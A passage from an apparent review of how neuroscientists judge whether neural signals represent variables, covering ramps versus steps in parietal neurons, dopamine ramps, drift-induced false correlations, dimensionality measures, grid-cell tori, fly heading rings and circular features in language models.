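The training had much less effect when the two locations were very close together or too far apart for such connections to link them. This makes a general bias towards reporting shorter distances an unlikely explanation. However, the researchers inferred the change in the connections from the training and did not measure it, so a change elsewhere in the visual system could have produced the same judgements.

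## Judging a match in time course

De Weerd's group compared a slow rise in firing with the time people took to report filling-in. Many other claims of representation depend on a match in time course, often between a signal and a variable that both climb. But researchers usually average firing rates over many trials, and the average can climb gradually even if the cell's firing rate never does on a single trial. Two different variables can also follow the same time course, and two unrelated signals that drift slowly will often correlate.

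### How sudden jumps average to a ramp

Suppose a cell fires at 20 spikes per second, then jumps to 60 and stays there. The time of the jump varies from trial to trial and is equally likely to fall anywhere between 200 and 800 milliseconds after the stimulus appears. At time t in that range, the share of trials that have already jumped is (t − 200)/600. Those trials are at 60 and the rest are at 20, so the average rate is:

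20 + 40 × (t − 200)/600

The average is a straight line that passes 40 at 500 milliseconds, although the cell doesn't fire at 40 on any trial. If stronger evidence made the jumps come sooner, between 200 and 500 milliseconds, the line would be twice as steep. The average would then climb faster with stronger evidence, as the average firing of the parietal cells does.

The variance of the rates across trials, which is their average squared distance from the mean, can help distinguish jumps from gradual accumulation. At 500 milliseconds every trial is 20 away from the mean, so the variance is 400. At 350 milliseconds three-quarters of the trials are 10 below the mean of 30 and a quarter are 30 above it, so the variance is 300. In general, if p is the share of trials that have jumped, the variance is 1,600 × p × (1 − p), which returns to zero once every trial has jumped.

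By contrast, in an accumulator that adds a small, independent random amount at each moment, the variances of these amounts add up, so the variance across trials grows in proportion to time. The table compares the jumping cell with an accumulator that has the same average and, at 500 milliseconds, the same variance.

| Time (ms) | Average rate | Variance with jumps | Variance with accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
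| 200 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 350 | 30 | 300 | 200 |
| 500 | 40 | 400 | 400 |
| 650 | 50 | 300 | 600 |
| 800 | 60 | 0 | 800 |

The contrast is weaker in real data. If the cell jumps up on some trials and down on others, the variance stays high after every trial has jumped. If an accumulator stops when it reaches a bound, its variance can fall, because more and more trials are at the same level. Researchers also have to estimate the rates from a few spikes. In a 50-millisecond window, a cell firing at 20 spikes per second produces one spike on average, and a cell firing at 60 produces three. If spikes are randomly timed, the variance of the count at 500 milliseconds would be 2 for a cell that always fired at 40, and 3 for the jumping cell. A small error in the assumed randomness of the spikes could hide that difference.

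Correlations between different moments of the same trial provide another test. In the jumping cell, the rates at 350 and 500 milliseconds correlate at 0.58 across trials, and so do the rates at 500 and 650. In the accumulator, the first correlation is 0.71 and the second is 0.82. The correlation increases because a later total shares more of its history with the total 150 milliseconds before it.

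### Ramps and steps in the lateral intraparietal area

Many of the best-known climbing curves come from Jamie Roitman and Michael Shadlen's 2002 version of the moving-dots task, in which monkeys could answer as soon as they were ready. The average firing of cells in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) climbed before the monkey looked at the target in the cell's response field, the part of the scene the cell responds to.

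Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015), in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, tested whether such averages could come from firing rates that jump on individual trials. They chose 40 LIP cells whose average firing ramped. The monkeys had to wait half a second after the motion ended before answering. The researchers fitted two models to each cell's spikes, without using the monkeys' choices. In the ramping model, the firing rate drifts at a speed that depends on the strength of the motion, with random fluctuations, until it reaches an upper bound. In the stepping model, the rate jumps once, up or down, and the motion affects the timing and direction of the jump.

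The stepping model scored better for 31 of the 40 cells, based on how probable each model made the observed spikes, with a penalty for flexibility. The evidence was strong for stepping in 25 cells and for ramping in 6. Both models reproduced the average curves fairly well, with the stepping model accounting for 94% of their variation and the ramping model for 78%. They differed more on the variance across trials. The stepping model accounted for 40% of its variation, while the ramping model predicted it worse than a constant would have. The direction of the inferred step also predicted the monkey's choice better than the spike count did.

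Latimer and colleagues did not conclude that the brain makes decisions in one jump. If different cells jump at different times on the same trial, their combined activity could still ramp. Alternatively, another area could accumulate the evidence and send LIP only the outcome. The average LIP curve would then look just like accumulated evidence, but the cells would represent a finished choice.

Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on “Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps”*, argued that earlier experiments ruled out both possibilities. If LIP cells signalled only the outcome, they should stay at an intermediate rate until just before the response, however long the monkey took. But in Roitman and Shadlen's data, the average rate before slow responses rose gradually. In another experiment, monkeys saw a sequence of shapes, each favouring one of the answers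 by a different amount. LIP cells changed their firing after each shape according to the evidence it provided. If each cell could jump only once, later shapes should have had less effect on average, because more cells would already have jumped. The effect of later shapes did not diminish.

They also argued that the comparison was biased towards stepping. The monkey's accuracy didn't improve with longer viewing over the range that Latimer's group used, which suggests that the monkey used only part of the motion. Shadlen and colleagues estimated from a later experiment with the same monkey that it typically accumulated evidence for about 250 milliseconds, although trials lasted 500 to 1,000. The accumulation could have begun at a different time on each trial. The stepping model allowed for variable timing, but the ramping model had to start at a fixed time. A short ramp that begins at an unpredictable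 moment is hard to distinguish from a step when there are only a few spikes.

In their *Response to Comment on “Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex” (2016)*, Latimer's group replied that these points did not bear on their finding that stepping described most of the spike trains better than the standard ramping model did. This is a fair defence of the statistical result, but to determine what LIP represents, we also need to know whether the ramping model fit worse because it was gradual or because of some other assumption.

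Later comparisons suggest that another assumption was partly responsible. The original ramping model had no minimum firing rate above zero, so it described cells poorly when they settled at a low rate after strong motion in the unfavoured direction. In *No cause for pause* (2017), Latimer, Huk and Pillow added a baseline to the ramping model, as Ariel Zylberberg and Shadlen had proposed, and found that each model then described about half the cells better. Many of the cells for which ramping became the better description did not have classic ramping averages. They also found that tests based on correlations between activity at different times could not reliably distinguish the models in their data.

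Zoltowski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons*, found that the stepping model still fit better when they allowed for spikes that were not randomly timed. It lost its advantage when they gave the ramping model a baseline and let its output flatten at high rates. But for many cells, the improved ramping model required very large random fluctuations. In the earlier example, the accumulator took 300 milliseconds to reach a standard deviation of 20 spikes per second. If its variance grew ten times as fast, it would take only 30 milliseconds, and a single trial could look much like a jump. Zoltowski and colleagues therefore suggested that "stepping" and "ramping" might not be so distinct.

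### Following one decision in many cells

Recording from many cells at once avoids some of the uncertainty, because together they produce enough spikes to estimate a signal on a single trial. Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024), in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, recorded from 54 to 203 LIP neurons at a time while two monkeys judged moving dots and answered when ready. They reduced the firing rates at each moment to one number, a weighted sum.

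On single trials this number wandered up and down instead of following the smooth average. Its variance across trials grew with time, though more slowly later on, as the researchers would expect if accumulation stops at a bound and firing rates cannot fall below zero. After a correction for variance from other sources, its correlations between different times were close to those of an accumulator. The researchers got similar results when they chose the weights to produce a ramp, used the pattern that explained the most variance in the population, or averaged the cells whose response fields overlapped one of the targets.

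The signal also predicted the monkey's behavior. Among trials with the same motion, the monkey was more likely to choose the target on the side opposite the recorded hemisphere when the signal was higher, and it made that choice faster. This relationship grew stronger as the trial went on. Once Steinemann and colleagues accounted for the signal's value at 550 milliseconds, earlier values added much less to the prediction. An accumulator should behave this way because its later total already includes the earlier one. Two unrelated ramps might have similar averages, but we wouldn't expect them to show this pattern.

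About 5 to 10% of the recorded neurons preferred one direction of motion and seemed to carry the momentary evidence. They began to distinguish directions about 100 milliseconds before the target cells did, and their weak relationship with the choice did not strengthen over time. These differences help distinguish signals of momentary evidence from signals of accumulated evidence.

These results are strong evidence that the LIP population follows something like accumulated evidence, but they don't show that each cell ramps. Suppose 25 cells each jump from 20 to 60 at independent times. At 500 milliseconds their average has a variance of 400/25, or 16, so it stays close to the same ramp on every trial, leaving little variation that could predict the choice. The wandering that Steinemann's group found therefore requires cells to vary together. Individual cells could accumulate evidence, or they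 could jump at times that depend on a shared accumulated total.

The signal also contains more than evidence. When the dots had no overall direction, the average signal still rose, which Steinemann and colleagues attribute to urgency, a signal that grows with time and pushes the monkey to answer. A model of evidence alone would not predict this rise, so "accumulated evidence" is at best shorthand for evidence plus urgency.

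In *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions*, Stine, Trautmann and colleagues (2023) recorded simultaneously from LIP and the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps control eye movements. The two areas had similar average activity, but on single trials LIP activity drifted and wandered like an accumulator, while the superior colliculus produced bursts. The averages alone could therefore have supported the same claim about both areas.

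The one-number description may also depend on the task. In most of these experiments, the monkey uses a single eye movement to report both that it has decided and what it has decided. Zylberberg and Shadlen (2026), in *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations*, separated the two reports. Their monkeys looked at a neutral target when they had finished deciding, and later looked at the target for their answer. As the title indicates, they interpret the activity in parietal cortex as distinct representations that remain coordinated.

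### Matching parts of a ramp to parts of a model

Accumulator models have parameters for when accumulation begins, how fast evidence accumulates on average and how much is needed for a response. In *Relating accumulator model parameters and neural dynamics*, Purcell and Palmeri (2016) simulated accumulators to find out when these parameters can be read from the start, slope and final height of a neural curve. In some cases the neural measures could distinguish models that predicted the same behaviour. But changing different parameters sometimes produced much the same activity, so the parameters did not correspond one-to-one to features of the curve.

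Random fluctuations explain part of the difficulty. Suppose an accumulator's activity must climb by 40 spikes per second before the animal responds, and the parameter that sets its mean rate of accumulation is the same on every trial. If random fluctuations make one trial end after 400 milliseconds and another after 800, the activity climbs at an average of 0.1 spikes per second per millisecond on the first and 0.05 on the second. A researcher who sorts the trials by response time will therefore find a slope twice as steep on the fast trials as on the slow ones, although the parameter never changed. Purcell and Palmeri recommend modelling behaviour and neural activity together for this reason.

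A model can also fit behaviour well for the wrong reasons. Accumulator models usually explain careful, slow responses by a higher threshold. In 2012 Richard Heitz and Jeffrey Schall reported that movement-related cells in the frontal cortex of monkeys reached a lower final firing rate when the monkeys favoured accuracy than when they hurried. The height of the neural curve therefore isn't simply the model's threshold, although the behavioural model could still be right if a later stage combines the activity differently. Schall (2019) argues that the value of combining such models with recordings depends on whether the models' parameters can be mapped to neural measures.

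A similar problem arises in rats. *Neural population dynamics underlying evidence accumulation in multiple rat brain regions* describes accumulator models fitted to choices and neural activity together. Each brain region required a different accumulator, and all of them differed from the one that best described choices alone. So ramps in several regions may not represent the same variable. Simen (2012), in *Evidence Accumulator or Decision Threshold*, raises the possibility that cortical activity that looks like accumulation instead belongs to the mechanism that applies the threshold.

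A cell can also track a decision without its firing rate ramping. In *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex*, Genkin, Shenoy and colleagues (2025) studied an area involved in preparing movements. From the spikes, they inferred a single decision variable and a curve for each cell relating its firing rate to that variable. The cells had diverse curves but followed the same variable, which predicted the monkeys' choices. If the variable climbs from 0 to 1 and a cell fires fastest at 0.5, the cell's firing will rise and then fall, so a search for ramps will miss it. The inferred dynamics suggested that the population settles towards one of two stable states, instead of adding up evidence in the simplest way.

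The relation between a cell's firing and the variable can change during a trial. In *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions*, the model gives each neuron one weight while evidence accumulates and another once the total reaches a bound. If the total stops at 10 and a cell's weight changes from 2 to 5, the cell's input jumps from 20 to 50. Firing can therefore step without a step in the variable, and it can change after the animal has committed to a choice even if evidence is no longer accumulating.

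### Value and its rate of change

Better recordings of single trials cannot separate two variables that have the same time course on every trial. Researchers who study dopamine, a chemical that some midbrain neurons release in many parts of the brain, have faced this problem in distinguishing the value of a reward from the error in predicting it.

Dopamine neurons often fire in a brief burst when an animal receives an unexpected reward. Many researchers interpret these bursts as reward prediction errors, which measure how much better an outcome is than the animal expected. But dopamine release also rises slowly as an animal approaches a reward. Mohebi, Pettibone and colleagues (2019) describe this rise as mirroring the expectation of reward. They found that release in part of the nucleus accumbens, a forebrain region that receives dopamine, followed changing expectations even when the firing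 of midbrain dopamine cells did not. On this interpretation, slow dopamine signals represent value and don't need to come from changes in firing.

The shape of the climb can't be used to distinguish value from prediction error. Suppose the value of each position along a corridor is 10% higher than that of the position before it, so the values are 1, 1.10, 1.21 and 1.33. The increases are 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12, which also grow by 10% each step (apart from rounding). This is true of any exponential curve, because its rate of change is proportional to its height. A signal that matches either the values or the increases will therefore match the other just as well after a change of scale.

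Kim, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Framework for Dopamine Signals across Timescales*, broke the connection by putting mice in a virtual corridor and changing how the scene moved. Sometimes they teleported the mouse forward. In the example with 10% growth, a teleport from position 10 to position 20 has very different effects on the two quantities:

| | Just before the teleport | At the teleport | One step later |
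|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 2.6 | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| Change in value | 0.24 | 4.1 | 0.67 |

At the teleport, a value signal should jump to a new level and keep climbing from there, while a signal for the change in value should spike and then drop back to a gentler ramp. The mouse's speed provides another test, because doubling it leaves the value of each position the same but makes value change almost twice as fast.

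The dopamine signals followed the change in value. Kim and colleagues saw brief responses to the teleports and larger signals when the scene moved faster. They found ramps in the firing of dopamine neurons, in calcium signals from their cell bodies and axons, and in dopamine concentrations in the striatum, a region deep in the forebrain. The ramps in firing are also evidence against the idea that ramps arise only where dopamine is released, at least in this task.

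The speed test is less decisive than the teleport test. A mouse that knows it is moving faster can expect its reward sooner, which might raise its estimate of value. But a higher value would not explain a response that rises at a teleport and then quickly falls, because the mouse is still closer to the reward when the response falls.

One further step is necessary to call this signal a prediction error. In temporal difference learning, a method from machine learning that many theories of dopamine use, the error is:

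δ = r + γV′ − V

Here r is any reward received now, V is the value of the previous position, V′ is the value of the new one, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards worth less. Before the reward arrives, r is zero. If value grows by 10% per step and γ is 0.95, δ is 0.95 × 1.10 × V − V, or 0.045V, so the error grows with value. But if γ is about 0.91, the discounting cancels the growth and the error is zero throughout. An animal that has learned the values perfectly should have no errors in a predictable corridor.

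A persistent ramp therefore requires the animal's values to rise more steeply than discounting alone would make them rise. *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal phasic and ramping reward prediction error* reports that a learning model of this kind could account for both the bursts and the ramps in another virtual navigation task, where the ramp became steeper with learning. In *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, mice ran down a virtual hallway for sucrose, and dopamine ramped when the interval between trials was short but not when it was long. The hallway was the same in both conditions, so a theory of the ramp also has to explain why the wait between trials changes how value or errors about it develop within a trial.

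### Correlations between drifting signals

Experiments on learning can produce a match even when the neural signal has nothing to do with the task. Suppose a rat repeatedly chooses between a left and a right lever, and the chance of reward on each changes from time to time. An action value is the reward the rat expects from a choice. In a common model, each time the rat chooses an action, the value of that action moves a fraction of the way towards the outcome. If the fraction is 0.1 and the left lever has a value of 0.5, a reward of 1 raises the value to 0.55.

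Action values therefore change slowly, and so does the recorded firing of many neurons, perhaps because the animal becomes tired or less thirsty or because the electrode moves slightly. The statistician Udny Yule warned in 1926 that series like these often produce "nonsense-correlations". The usual test of a correlation assumes that each trial provides new information, but each point in a slowly changing series mostly repeats the last.

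Lag-one autocorrelation measures this repetition by correlating a series with itself one trial later. Suppose two unrelated series have lag-one autocorrelations a and b, and each point depends only on the point before it plus new noise. With N trials, the effective sample size for their correlation is approximately:

N × (1 − ab)/(1 + ab)

With 400 trials and both autocorrelations at 0.95, ab is 0.9025 and the effective sample size is about 20. In the table, the action value's autocorrelation stays at 0.95 while the neuron's varies. The last column gives the share of unrelated neurons that would pass the ordinary 5% test, which requires a correlation of only about 0.10.

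| Autocorrelation of the neuron | Effective sample size | Correct 5% threshold | Unrelated neurons that pass the ordinary test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 0.10 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 272 | 0.12 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 142 | 0.16 | 24% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.44 | 66% |

Even an autocorrelation of 0.2, which is easy to overlook, doubles the rate of false positives. Recording more neurons doesn't help, since the same share of unrelated cells will pass the test. A paper could report that a quarter of the cells in an area represent action value when none of them do.

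Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, argued that this problem affected much of the evidence for action-value neurons in the striatum. They applied standard analyses to cells that could not have represented the values, including cells recorded from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats and paired with values from simulated learners. The analyses still identified many of these cells as action-value neurons. A likelihood ratio requires this kind of comparison with irrelevant cells, and here it showed that a match was common even when the claim of representation was false.

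Their other objection would apply even if nothing drifted. An animal's probability of choosing left rises with the value of left and falls with the value of right, so a cell that represents this probability should correlate with both values. Researchers often classify a cell as an action-value neuron if its firing has a significant relationship with one value but not the other. If an experiment has a 50% chance of detecting each relationship, independently, it will detect exactly one in half the cells that represent the probability of choosing left, and misclassify them as action-value neurons. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein concluded that every study they examined was open to at least one of the two objections. When they reanalysed cells from the basal ganglia, which include the striatum, with a method that avoided these problems, they found no evidence of action values.

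Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, accepted that earlier estimates might have been too high. They reanalysed recordings from the striatum, frontal cortex and hippocampus with several tests that allowed for slow changes. More cells were related to action value than drift alone could explain, but these signals were mixed with signals about other decision variables. This is good evidence that the correlations were not all false. It is weaker evidence for dedicated action-value neurons, because a cell that carries several variables could contribute to many different calculations.

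The two groups disagree partly because a test that removes false correlations can also remove real ones. One control compares a neuron's activity with the action values from its own session and with those from other sessions. If there are 20 comparable sessions in all and the neuron is unrelated to value, its own session has a one in 20 chance of giving the strongest correlation, so the test has a 5% false positive rate and needs no formula for the drift. But if the experimenter changes the rewards on a similar schedule every day, the values from different sessions will resemble one another, and even a true action-value neuron may fail the test.

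Other tests shift one series in time relative to the other, or generate artificial neurons with the same autocorrelation as the real one. Shifting preserves the slow changes within each series, but joining the end of a drifting series to its beginning creates an abrupt change that wasn't in the original. The quality of the artificial neurons depends on the model of drift used to generate them. Researchers could instead correlate the changes from one trial to the next, which removes much of the drift. But with a learning fraction of 0.1, a single outcome between 0 and 1 changes the value by at most 0.1, so noise may hide a real relationship.

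An experimenter can avoid much of this problem by using cues to show the value of each action and changing the cues at random from trial to trial. The values then have almost no autocorrelation, so 400 trials again count as about 400 independent ones. For this reason, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein proposed designs in which values do not drift. To separate action value from choice probability, the experimenter also has to vary the values so that each one can change while the probability of choosing left stays the same. Even then, values that an animal reads from a cue may depend on different cells from values it learns by trial and error.

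## Judging a match in dimensionality or geometric form

Slow drift can also mislead researchers who study many neurons together. They plot the population's activity at each moment as a point and look at the cloud of points from a recording. If the cloud forms a ring and the animal's heading is an angle, or if the cloud has three dimensions and the task has three variables, they may conclude that the neurons represent those variables.

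### Counting the dimensions of neural activity

Most counts of dimensions begin with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA subtracts each neuron's average rate, then finds the direction along which the cloud of points varies most, called the first principal component. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. The variance of the points along a component is its eigenvalue, λ.

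Suppose three neurons give eigenvalues of 4, 1 and 1. One common method counts the components needed to reach a fixed share of the total variance. The first component accounts for 67% and the first two for 83%, so the activity has two dimensions if the threshold is 80% and three if it is 90%. The participation ratio needs no threshold:

(Σλ)²/Σλ²

The eigenvalues add up to 6 and their squares add up to 18, so the ratio of the squared sum to the sum of squares is 36/18, or 2. It would be 1 if one component had all the variance and 3 if the three components had equal shares. The 2 is an effective number of dimensions, since the points vary in three directions and don't all lie in one plane.

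Noise can raise the participation ratio a lot. Suppose a recording from 100 neurons has the same three eigenvalues, plus random noise with a variance of 0.1 in every direction. The first three eigenvalues become 4.1, 1.1 and 1.1, the other 97 become 0.1, and the ratio rises from 2 to about 12.7. Averaging over 100 repetitions would cut the noise variance to 0.001 and bring the ratio back to about 2.1, but it would also remove any real activity that differed between repetitions.

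The number of components PCA needs also depends on the length of the time step. With a shorter step, two neurons must fire closer together in time to count as correlated, so PCA finds fewer shared patterns and needs more components. Humphries (2020), in *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction*, warns that this choice alone can change the number by orders of magnitude. Even when researchers agree on the number, they may disagree about whether it is large. Carsen Stringer and colleagues imaged about 10,000 neurons in the primary visual cortex of mice and found that 128 shared components accounted for about 86% of the variance, which they took as evidence of high-dimensional activity. Humphries points out that someone else could call it low-dimensional, and that the study's half-second time step would have lowered the number.

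### One variable in many dimensions

A wire is one-dimensional because a single number, the distance along it, identifies any point on it. A bent wire, though, may need two or three dimensions of space to contain it. *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (Jazayeri and Ostojic, 2021) makes the same distinction for neural activity, where each pattern of activity is a point and the recorded patterns form a cloud. The intrinsic dimension is the number of independent variables needed to specify a point in the cloud. The embedding dimension, which PCA measures, is the number of straight directions needed to contain the cloud, or most of its variance. Claims about representation are usually about the intrinsic dimension.

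A population's participation ratio can differ widely from the number of variables it encodes, even when it encodes only one angle. Suppose nine cells respond to an animal's heading, and each fires at 10 spikes per second for one of nine headings 40 degrees apart and is silent for the rest. The nine headings give nine equidistant points. Three equidistant points form a triangle in two dimensions, and nine spread equally across eight dimensions, so PCA finds eight equal components and the participation ratio is 8. Now suppose the cells have broad tuning, and each fires at 10 + 10 cos(d) spikes per second, where d is the angle between the heading and the cell's preferred heading. The same nine headings then form a flat circle and the participation ratio is 2, though the heading can be identified perfectly in both cases.

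The activity of the nine narrowly tuned cells also does not preserve the order of the headings. The pattern of activity for north is as far from the pattern for a neighbouring heading as it is from the pattern for a heading on the other side of the circle, so a researcher who looked only at distances would find no ring. If the tuning curves overlap a little, the distances reveal a ring, but it may twist through many dimensions. Rishidev Chaudhuri and colleagues found such a ring in the head-direction cells of mice. One angle specified the population's activity and matched the direction of the animal's head, but the ring's embedding dimension was much larger than one.

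De and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds*, calculated how large the difference can become for cells with bell-shaped tuning curves that differ only in where they peak. When the cells encode a single angle, the number of components needed to capture a given share of the variance grows as 1/σ, where σ is the width of the tuning curve. By their formula, capturing 95% of the variance takes about 6 components when the width is 7.5% of the circle and about 44 when it is 1%.

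The number of dimensions grows at least exponentially with the number of variables. De and Chaudhuri found that, for eight variables and fairly broad tuning, capturing 95% of the variance would take more than 600,000 dimensions, given enough neurons. They assumed noise-free firing rates, so the excess doesn't come from too little data. A participation ratio far above the number of variables is therefore weak evidence against the claim that a signal represents those variables. The two numbers may be fairly close for cells with very broad tuning, such as many head-direction cells.

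A simple task can make the count of dimensions too low because, as Humphries notes, it may use only a few of the dimensions that a population can reach. Suppose an experimenter shows dots moving in two directions at two strengths and averages the activity for each combination. This gives four points, which always fit in three dimensions, however many neurons there are. A theory with three variables (direction, strength and the combination of the two) will then match the data unless the activity happens to fill fewer dimensions. A researcher can check whether the task has set the limit by adding conditions and seeing whether the count keeps rising. In one study Humphries describes, 674 neurons in a monkey's object-recognition cortex responded to 806 images, and the researchers extrapolated to a total of about 100 dimensions.

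### Shapes that analysis creates

PCA can also turn random drift into an orderly curve. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) studied random walks in spaces with many more dimensions than steps. They proved that for a long walk the share of variance in component k is 6/(π²k²), which gives about 61% for the first component and 15% for the second. The participation ratio of such a walk is 2.5. A researcher could easily conclude that two or three variables drive activity that is only drifting at random.

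The walk's path along component k is a cosine wave that completes k half-cycles from start to end. The table gives the first two waves, each scaled to run between −1 and 1.

| Share of the walk completed | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 25% | 0.71 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | −1 |
| 75% | −0.71 | 0 |
| 100% | −1 | 1 |

If we plot one column against the other, we get a smooth arch, even though the walk never turned back towards its starting point. (The arch is upside down here, but the sign of a component is arbitrary.) This happens because moments close together in time have similar activity, so the first component, which has the most variance, is a slow trend from start to finish. The second component must be uncorrelated with that trend, and the slowest such pattern goes out and comes back. Someone who found this arch in a recording might say that the first component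 represents elapsed time and the second rises and falls with a decision.

Maxwell Shinn reported a related problem in 2023. In a commentary on his work, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) explain that PCA produces oscillating components from signals that are smooth and shifted in time relative to one another. For example, if cells fire once each, in sequence, the components will look like waves even though no cell oscillates. Dyer and Kording add that jPCA, a method that looks for rotations in population activity, can find rotations that don't exist.

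To judge whether a shape is informative, researchers need to know how often the same analysis finds it in null data, which lack the structure in question. The claim being tested depends on which null data they use.

| Null data | What they keep | What they remove |
|---|---|---|
| A random walk or smoothed noise for each neuron, as slow as its real activity | How slowly each neuron changes | Any relation to the task or to other neurons |
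| Each neuron's recording, shifted by a different random time | Each neuron's own pattern of firing | The coordination of neurons at each moment |
| The real cloud of points, with shuffled labels | The shape of the cloud | The match between positions in the cloud and values of the variable |
| Artificial activity with the real correlations across times, neurons and conditions | Everything those correlations explain | Any further structure |

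An arch would survive the first of these, so its likelihood ratio as evidence of a task variable is close to 1. Waves from a sequence of cells would survive the second, because shifting the cells only changes the order in which they fire. Shuffling the labels tests whether the points on a ring are in the right order, but not whether the ring is an artifact of the analysis.

### A torus in grid cells

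Grid cells provide one of the best cases for reading the geometric form of a neural signal. Each of these cells, found in the entorhinal cortex, fires at many places in a room, which form a triangular lattice across the floor. Cells in the same group, or module, have lattices with the same spacing and orientation but different positions. If the spacing is 50 centimetres, every cell in the module returns to its starting firing rate after a rat walks 50 centimetres along an axis of the lattice. Position along each of two such axes therefore works like an angle, and two independent angles form a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

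Richard Gardner and colleagues (2022) recorded from many hundreds of grid cells in rats and looked for a torus in their activity. They used persistent homology, a method that finds holes in a cloud of points and keeps those that remain over a wide range of scales. A torus is one connected piece with two independent loops and one enclosed cavity, and the activity of individual grid-cell modules had these features. The method doesn't depend on how the surface bends, so it avoids confusing intrinsic and embedding dimensions.

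Finding the torus in an awake rat adds little to what single cells had already shown, because any cells with matching lattices will trace a torus as the rat explores a room, whether or not they are connected to one another. Finding it during sleep is much more informative. A sleeping rat isn't moving through a room, so if each cell got its lattice separately from sensory inputs, there would be little reason to expect the cells to keep the same relations to one another. Gardner's group found that they did, which supports the theory that connections within the network hold its activity on the torus.

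The torus doesn't match the shape of the room. The floor is flat, but the activity of one module repeats every 50 centimetres across it, so the module can represent only a position within the repeating pattern. The brain would have to combine modules with different spacings to identify a unique place. The recordings also don't show that downstream cells use the torus. Showing that would require changing the activity and observing where the rat goes.

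### A ring in the fly's heading system

Researchers have made such changes in fruit flies. A group of neurons in the fly's brain sends branches into a doughnut-shaped structure, and in 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman saw a single bump of activity move around it as the fly turned. The bump still followed the fly's turns in darkness, though less accurately. As with the owl's auditory map, the physical layout of the cells is not the important match.

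If the possible states of activity form a ring, activity pushed off the ring should return to a single bump, and a bump moved to a new position should stay there. Sung Soo Kim and colleagues (2017) used light to activate neurons away from the existing bump. The old bump disappeared, and the circuit maintained the new one after the stimulation ended. Unconnected cells that each followed the direction of a visual landmark could trace the same ring in recordings, but they would not be expected to respond to the stimulation this way.

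Jonathan Green and colleagues (2019) tested whether the fly uses the position of the bump. Their flies kept walking in a constant direction until the researchers briefly rotated the bump by activating other neurons in the circuit. The flies then turned in the direction that would return the bump to its earlier position. This is close to what Shea's account of exploited correspondence requires, because the turn depended on a relation between neural states that corresponds to a relation between headings. The result is stronger evidence that the bump represents heading than its shape alone, and far stronger than a count of dimensions.

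### Grid-like units in trained networks

Researchers also use similarity of form to draw conclusions about brains from artificial networks. Ben Sorscher, Surya Ganguli and colleagues trained networks to do path integration, which means keeping track of one's position by adding up one's own movements. Some units developed hexagonal firing patterns like those of grid cells. This seemed to support the idea that animals have grid cells because path integration favours them.

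The researchers trained the network to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells, not to output coordinates. Sorscher's group theorises that training favours the patterns that best capture how similar the place cells' activity is at different locations. If this similarity depends only on the distance between the locations, the best patterns are waves, for the same reason that smooth data produce waves under PCA. If each simulated place cell also has a ring of suppression around its field, waves of one length dominate. If the units also can't have negative activity, training favours a combination of three waves at 60 degrees to one another, which forms a hexagonal lattice.

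Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete (2022) trained more than 11,000 networks with different settings. Most learned to path-integrate, but only a small share developed anything like grid cells. Whether they did depended on details of the simulated place cells, including the suppression around their fields, which Schaeffer's group argued was unrealistic. They concluded that the grids came more from choices researchers made after the fact than from the task.

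Sorscher and colleagues replied that these results agreed with their theory, which had already specified when hexagonal patterns should and shouldn't appear. This is a good defence of the theory, but it means accepting that path integration alone is not enough to produce grids. If most networks that can do the task have no grid-like units, finding them in a few specially designed networks is weak evidence that the task explains grid cells in animals. The remaining dispute is partly about biology, because the theory requires the similarity between real place cells' responses to have the right shape.

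### Circles and the statistics of text

Large language models process text in a series of layers, each of which updates a list of activations for every token (a word or part of a word). *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), by Joshua Engels and colleagues, reported that the activations for the days of the week lie around a circle in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, as do those for the months. When they changed the activations within the plane of the circle, the answers to questions about which day or month comes a given number of steps after another also changed. They concluded that Mistral 7B and another model, Llama 3 8B, use the circles for this kind of arithmetic.

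The circles could also come from patterns in the text. Suppose a score measures how much more often two season names occur near each other than expected by chance. In this invented table, neighbouring seasons have higher scores than opposite ones.

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Summer | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Autumn | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Winter | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

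Once we remove the average, this table has eigenvalues of 3, 3 and 1. The first component separates spring from autumn, the second separates summer from winter, and each gives the other two seasons a value of zero. Plotted on these two components, the seasons lie at equal intervals around a circle, in the right order. The third component raises spring and autumn and lowers summer and winter, which bends the circle like the edge of a saddle.

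Word-embedding models, which represent each word as a list of numbers, learn only from such scores. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) proved that these models will arrange a repeating series of words in circles if the scores depend only on the time between the words. A series that doesn't repeat, such as the years of history, gives an open curve with ripples. The predicted shapes agreed well with word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and with the activations of large language models.

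The circle of months survived even when Karkada and colleagues deleted every score between two months. Many other words are seasonal ("ski" occurs near "December" more often than near "August"), so the rest of the vocabulary contains enough information to put the months back in order. Words without a season, such as the names of numbers, did not preserve the circle.

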